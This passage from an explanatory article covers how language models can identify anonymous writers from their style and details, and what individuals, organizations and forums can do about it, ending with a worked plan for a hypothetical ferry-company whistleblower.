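Ines could also ask a chatbot to rewrite her clinic review. Desai and colleagues tested this defence by having AI paraphrase texts and then asking Claude Opus 5.5 who wrote them.

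| Texts | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Private peer reviews | about 41% | 15% |
| 34 stories by very familiar authors | 32 named | 27.5 named, on average |

The paraphrase removed more than half of the successes on the private reviews, about a third on Reddit and a seventh on the stories. The private reviews came from just six people, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

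A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of a text, so it also keeps the details that identify the author, such as a novelist's plot or a reviewer's usual objection. If a clinic nurse writes that she was the only nurse on nights when the X-ray machine broke, a chatbot will make the sentence smoother but leave her just as easy to identify. She has to take out the detail herself, or ask for a version that anyone on the clinic's staff could have written, and then check every fact that remains.

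AI rewriting seems to make people's styles more alike. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had people write essays with and without AI help. The essays were more similar to each other when the writers used a model trained on human feedback, but the similarity came from the model's sentences. The sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, found that AI suggestions pushed Indian writers towards American ways of writing.

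This suggests that Ines should have the model write the whole text from a list of facts rather than polish her draft. Claude Fable 5.2 rarely identified the writers of peer reviews that a detector had flagged as AI-generated. However, readers may distrust a review that sounds like a chatbot wrote it, and if Ines is the only person at the clinic who uses one, the bland prose is a clue to her identity.

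### Old posts and new accounts

Deleting old posts helps against people who read the forum and agents that search the web, but it doesn't change models that have already been trained. A model that learned Ines's style in 2025 will keep it after she deletes every post, because the numbers adjusted in training aren't connected to the forum's database. Archives and copied datasets may also keep her posts, and a company can train its next model on them.

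Splitting her life across accounts works better if Ines starts early. In the film test by Lermen and colleagues, users who had discussed many of the same films under both identities were far easier to match. She could use one account for rowing and another for work, never mention the same personal detail in both, and replace each after about a year. But she would lose the friends and reputation that come with a lasting username, which are the main reason many people use forums.

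A new account doesn't help someone who carries on the same conversations. If a person leaves a rowing forum in May and comes back in June under a new name with the same opinions about oars, readers can easily recognize them, even without a model's help.

### When someone is already looking

For a person hiding from an abuser, the address lists that companies sell are a more urgent concern than writing style. Consumer Reports (2024), in *Data Defense*, tested ways to remove volunteers' details from 13 people-search sites. Manual requests removed about 70% of the listings within four months. Paid services removed between 6% and 68%, so price is a poor guide to how well they work. Listings can reappear when a site buys new data, and the person then has to repeat the requests.

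Many US states run address confidentiality programmes, which give victims of stalking or domestic violence a substitute address for public records. This keeps their home address out of new records but doesn't remove it from old ones.

Ines can also ask the clinic to take down her staff photo and the rowing club to leave her surname off its results page. A domestic violence organization can help her decide which changes are safe to make first, because an abuser who is watching an account may react if the posts suddenly stop.

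### Publishing data about many people

One established way to protect a table of data is to make it k-anonymous, which means that every record shares its quasi-identifiers (details that can identify someone in combination) with at least k − 1 others. In Sweeney's Cambridge voter list, replacing the full date of birth with the year would cut the possible combinations from 365,000 to 1,000 (2 sexes × 5 ZIP codes × 100 birth years), with about 55 voters in each on average. The publisher would still have to merge the rarest groups, such as people in their late nineties. The table loses detail, and the method fails if everyone in a group has the same diagnosis, because anyone who knows that a person is in the group then knows their diagnosis.

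Differential privacy protects statistics by adding random noise to them. It limits how much one person's data can change the chance of any published result:

P(result with Ines's data) ≤ e^ε × P(same result without her data)

A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. For a simple count with ε = 1, the standard method has an average error of about 1, and including Ines can raise or lower the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. With ε = 0.1, the factor falls to about 1.1 and the average error rises to about 10. An error of that size would make a count of 12 night nurses useless but would barely affect a count of 12,000.

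Both techniques work poorly on free text. To make a table k-anonymous, someone must first list the columns that could identify people. In an interview, any sentence could identify the speaker, and no two interviews are alike. Differential privacy works by hiding one person's contribution among many, but an interview is a single person's contribution. A version of Ines's interview that was almost equally likely to have come from anyone would have to leave out nearly everything she said. Differential privacy can still help an organization publish totals from its interviews, such as how many nurses had considered quitting, which are often all that readers need.

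Language models can also help anonymize text. Older tools find and mask names, addresses and phone numbers. When Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments from their study through one such commercial tool, GPT-4 still correctly inferred where more than half of the writers lived. In a later paper, *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), they used one model to infer personal attributes and identify the phrases that revealed them. Another model then rewrote those phrases, and the two repeated the process. This protected people better than the commercial tool and kept more of the text's meaning.

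Such a system removes only the details its guessing model detects. It may blur a scientist's age and city but leave in an unusual experiment that leads directly to a published paper.

An organization should therefore try to identify the people in its own data before releasing it. At the price Li paid per transcript, searching for all 1,250 participants in Anthropic's interviews would have cost under $625. Unlike outside researchers, the organization knows who took part, so it can tell at once whether a name is right. It can then cut or rewrite any transcripts that led to the right person.

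If a test of 300 transcripts identifies nobody, the true identification rate could still be about 1%, or 12 people in 1,250. Next year's model may identify more people, and a colleague who heard about the experiment can recognize the scientist without any model. For sensitive material, the organization should give named researchers access under a contract that bans re-identification. Fewer people will use the data, but the organization can end their access, which it can't do once a file is public.

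### Limits on copying a whole site

Forums can slow bulk searches. Lermen and colleagues recommend limiting how fast anyone can download user data, detecting automated copying, and restricting bulk exports. If Hacker News let each visitor open only 100 profiles a day, one visitor would need almost two and a half years to copy the roughly 89,000 accounts that the researchers searched.

A determined company could get around a per-visitor limit by spreading its copying over hundreds of visitors, and a stalker reading one person's history wouldn't reach the limit. Restrictions also hurt people with good reasons to copy data. In 2023, Reddit began charging heavy users for access, which disrupted tools that volunteer moderators and researchers relied on, while older copies of its archive stayed in circulation.

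Reddit has also let users hide their posts from their profile page since 2025. This stops a casual visitor from reading them all in one place, but each post stays visible in the community where it appeared, and a search can still find it.

### A plan for a whistleblower

In an invented example, Marek is a mechanic at a ferry company with 1,200 employees. He has learned that the company signs off life-raft inspections that never happen, and he wants the public to know. He has a photo of an outdated inspection tag.

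A whistleblower would do better to start with a lawyer and the safety regulator than with a public post. In the EU, regulators must keep a whistleblower's identity confidential, with narrow exceptions. The law protects people who go public only in some cases, for example when an earlier report led to no action. Reporting privately is slower, but the employer may never get a text to analyse.

Marek should do all of this on his own phone or computer, off the company's network. Records of who opened a file can be more dangerous than writing style. In 2017, US investigators traced a leaked intelligence report after finding that only six people had printed it and that one of them had emailed the news site from a work computer. If Marek opens inspection records he has no reason to look at, rewriting won't protect him.

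Next, he should count how many people each detail leaves.

| Detail in the account | People who fit |
|---|---|
| Works for the company | 1,200 |
| Works in maintenance | 40 |
| Was on duty on the night in question | 8 |
| Helped to open the raft's locker | 2 |

The regulator needs the date and the locker to check his story, so he gives it both details in private. Any public version should stop at the second row.

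He gives the regulator the unedited original photo. An edit that moved the ferry to another port would let the company dismiss real evidence as fake. He doesn't publish the photo, because the angle might show where he stood, and the company could check that location against the staff rota.

If he writes something for the public, he lists the facts and uses an open model on his own computer to turn them into plain prose. He then checks each sentence against the table. He can also ask the model which of several colleagues wrote the text, but a wrong guess from a small model and a low familiarity rating for his name are both only mildly reassuring. He shouldn't enter the text and his colleagues' names into an online chatbot, because that would create a record connecting them. He leaves his old accounts alone, since deleting them in the week the story breaks would draw attention.

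With 40 people who fit and no other information, his manager has a 1 in 40 chance of picking him. But Marek complained about the rafts in the spring. If that makes him ten times as likely a source as each of the other 39, the chance that he is the source, as the manager sees it, is 10 / (10 + 39), or about 20%. If he had also published his own draft and its style fitted him three times as well as it fitted each colleague, the chance would be 30 / (30 + 39), or 43%. If he had mentioned the locker, leaving only him and one colleague, it would be 10 / 11, or 91%, even if he had disguised his style perfectly.

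The plan can only reduce the risk to about one in five, because he can't take back the complaint. A manager may also act on a one-in-five suspicion. Before he sends anything, Marek should ask the lawyer what protection he would have if the company guessed right, and decide whether he could accept losing the job.
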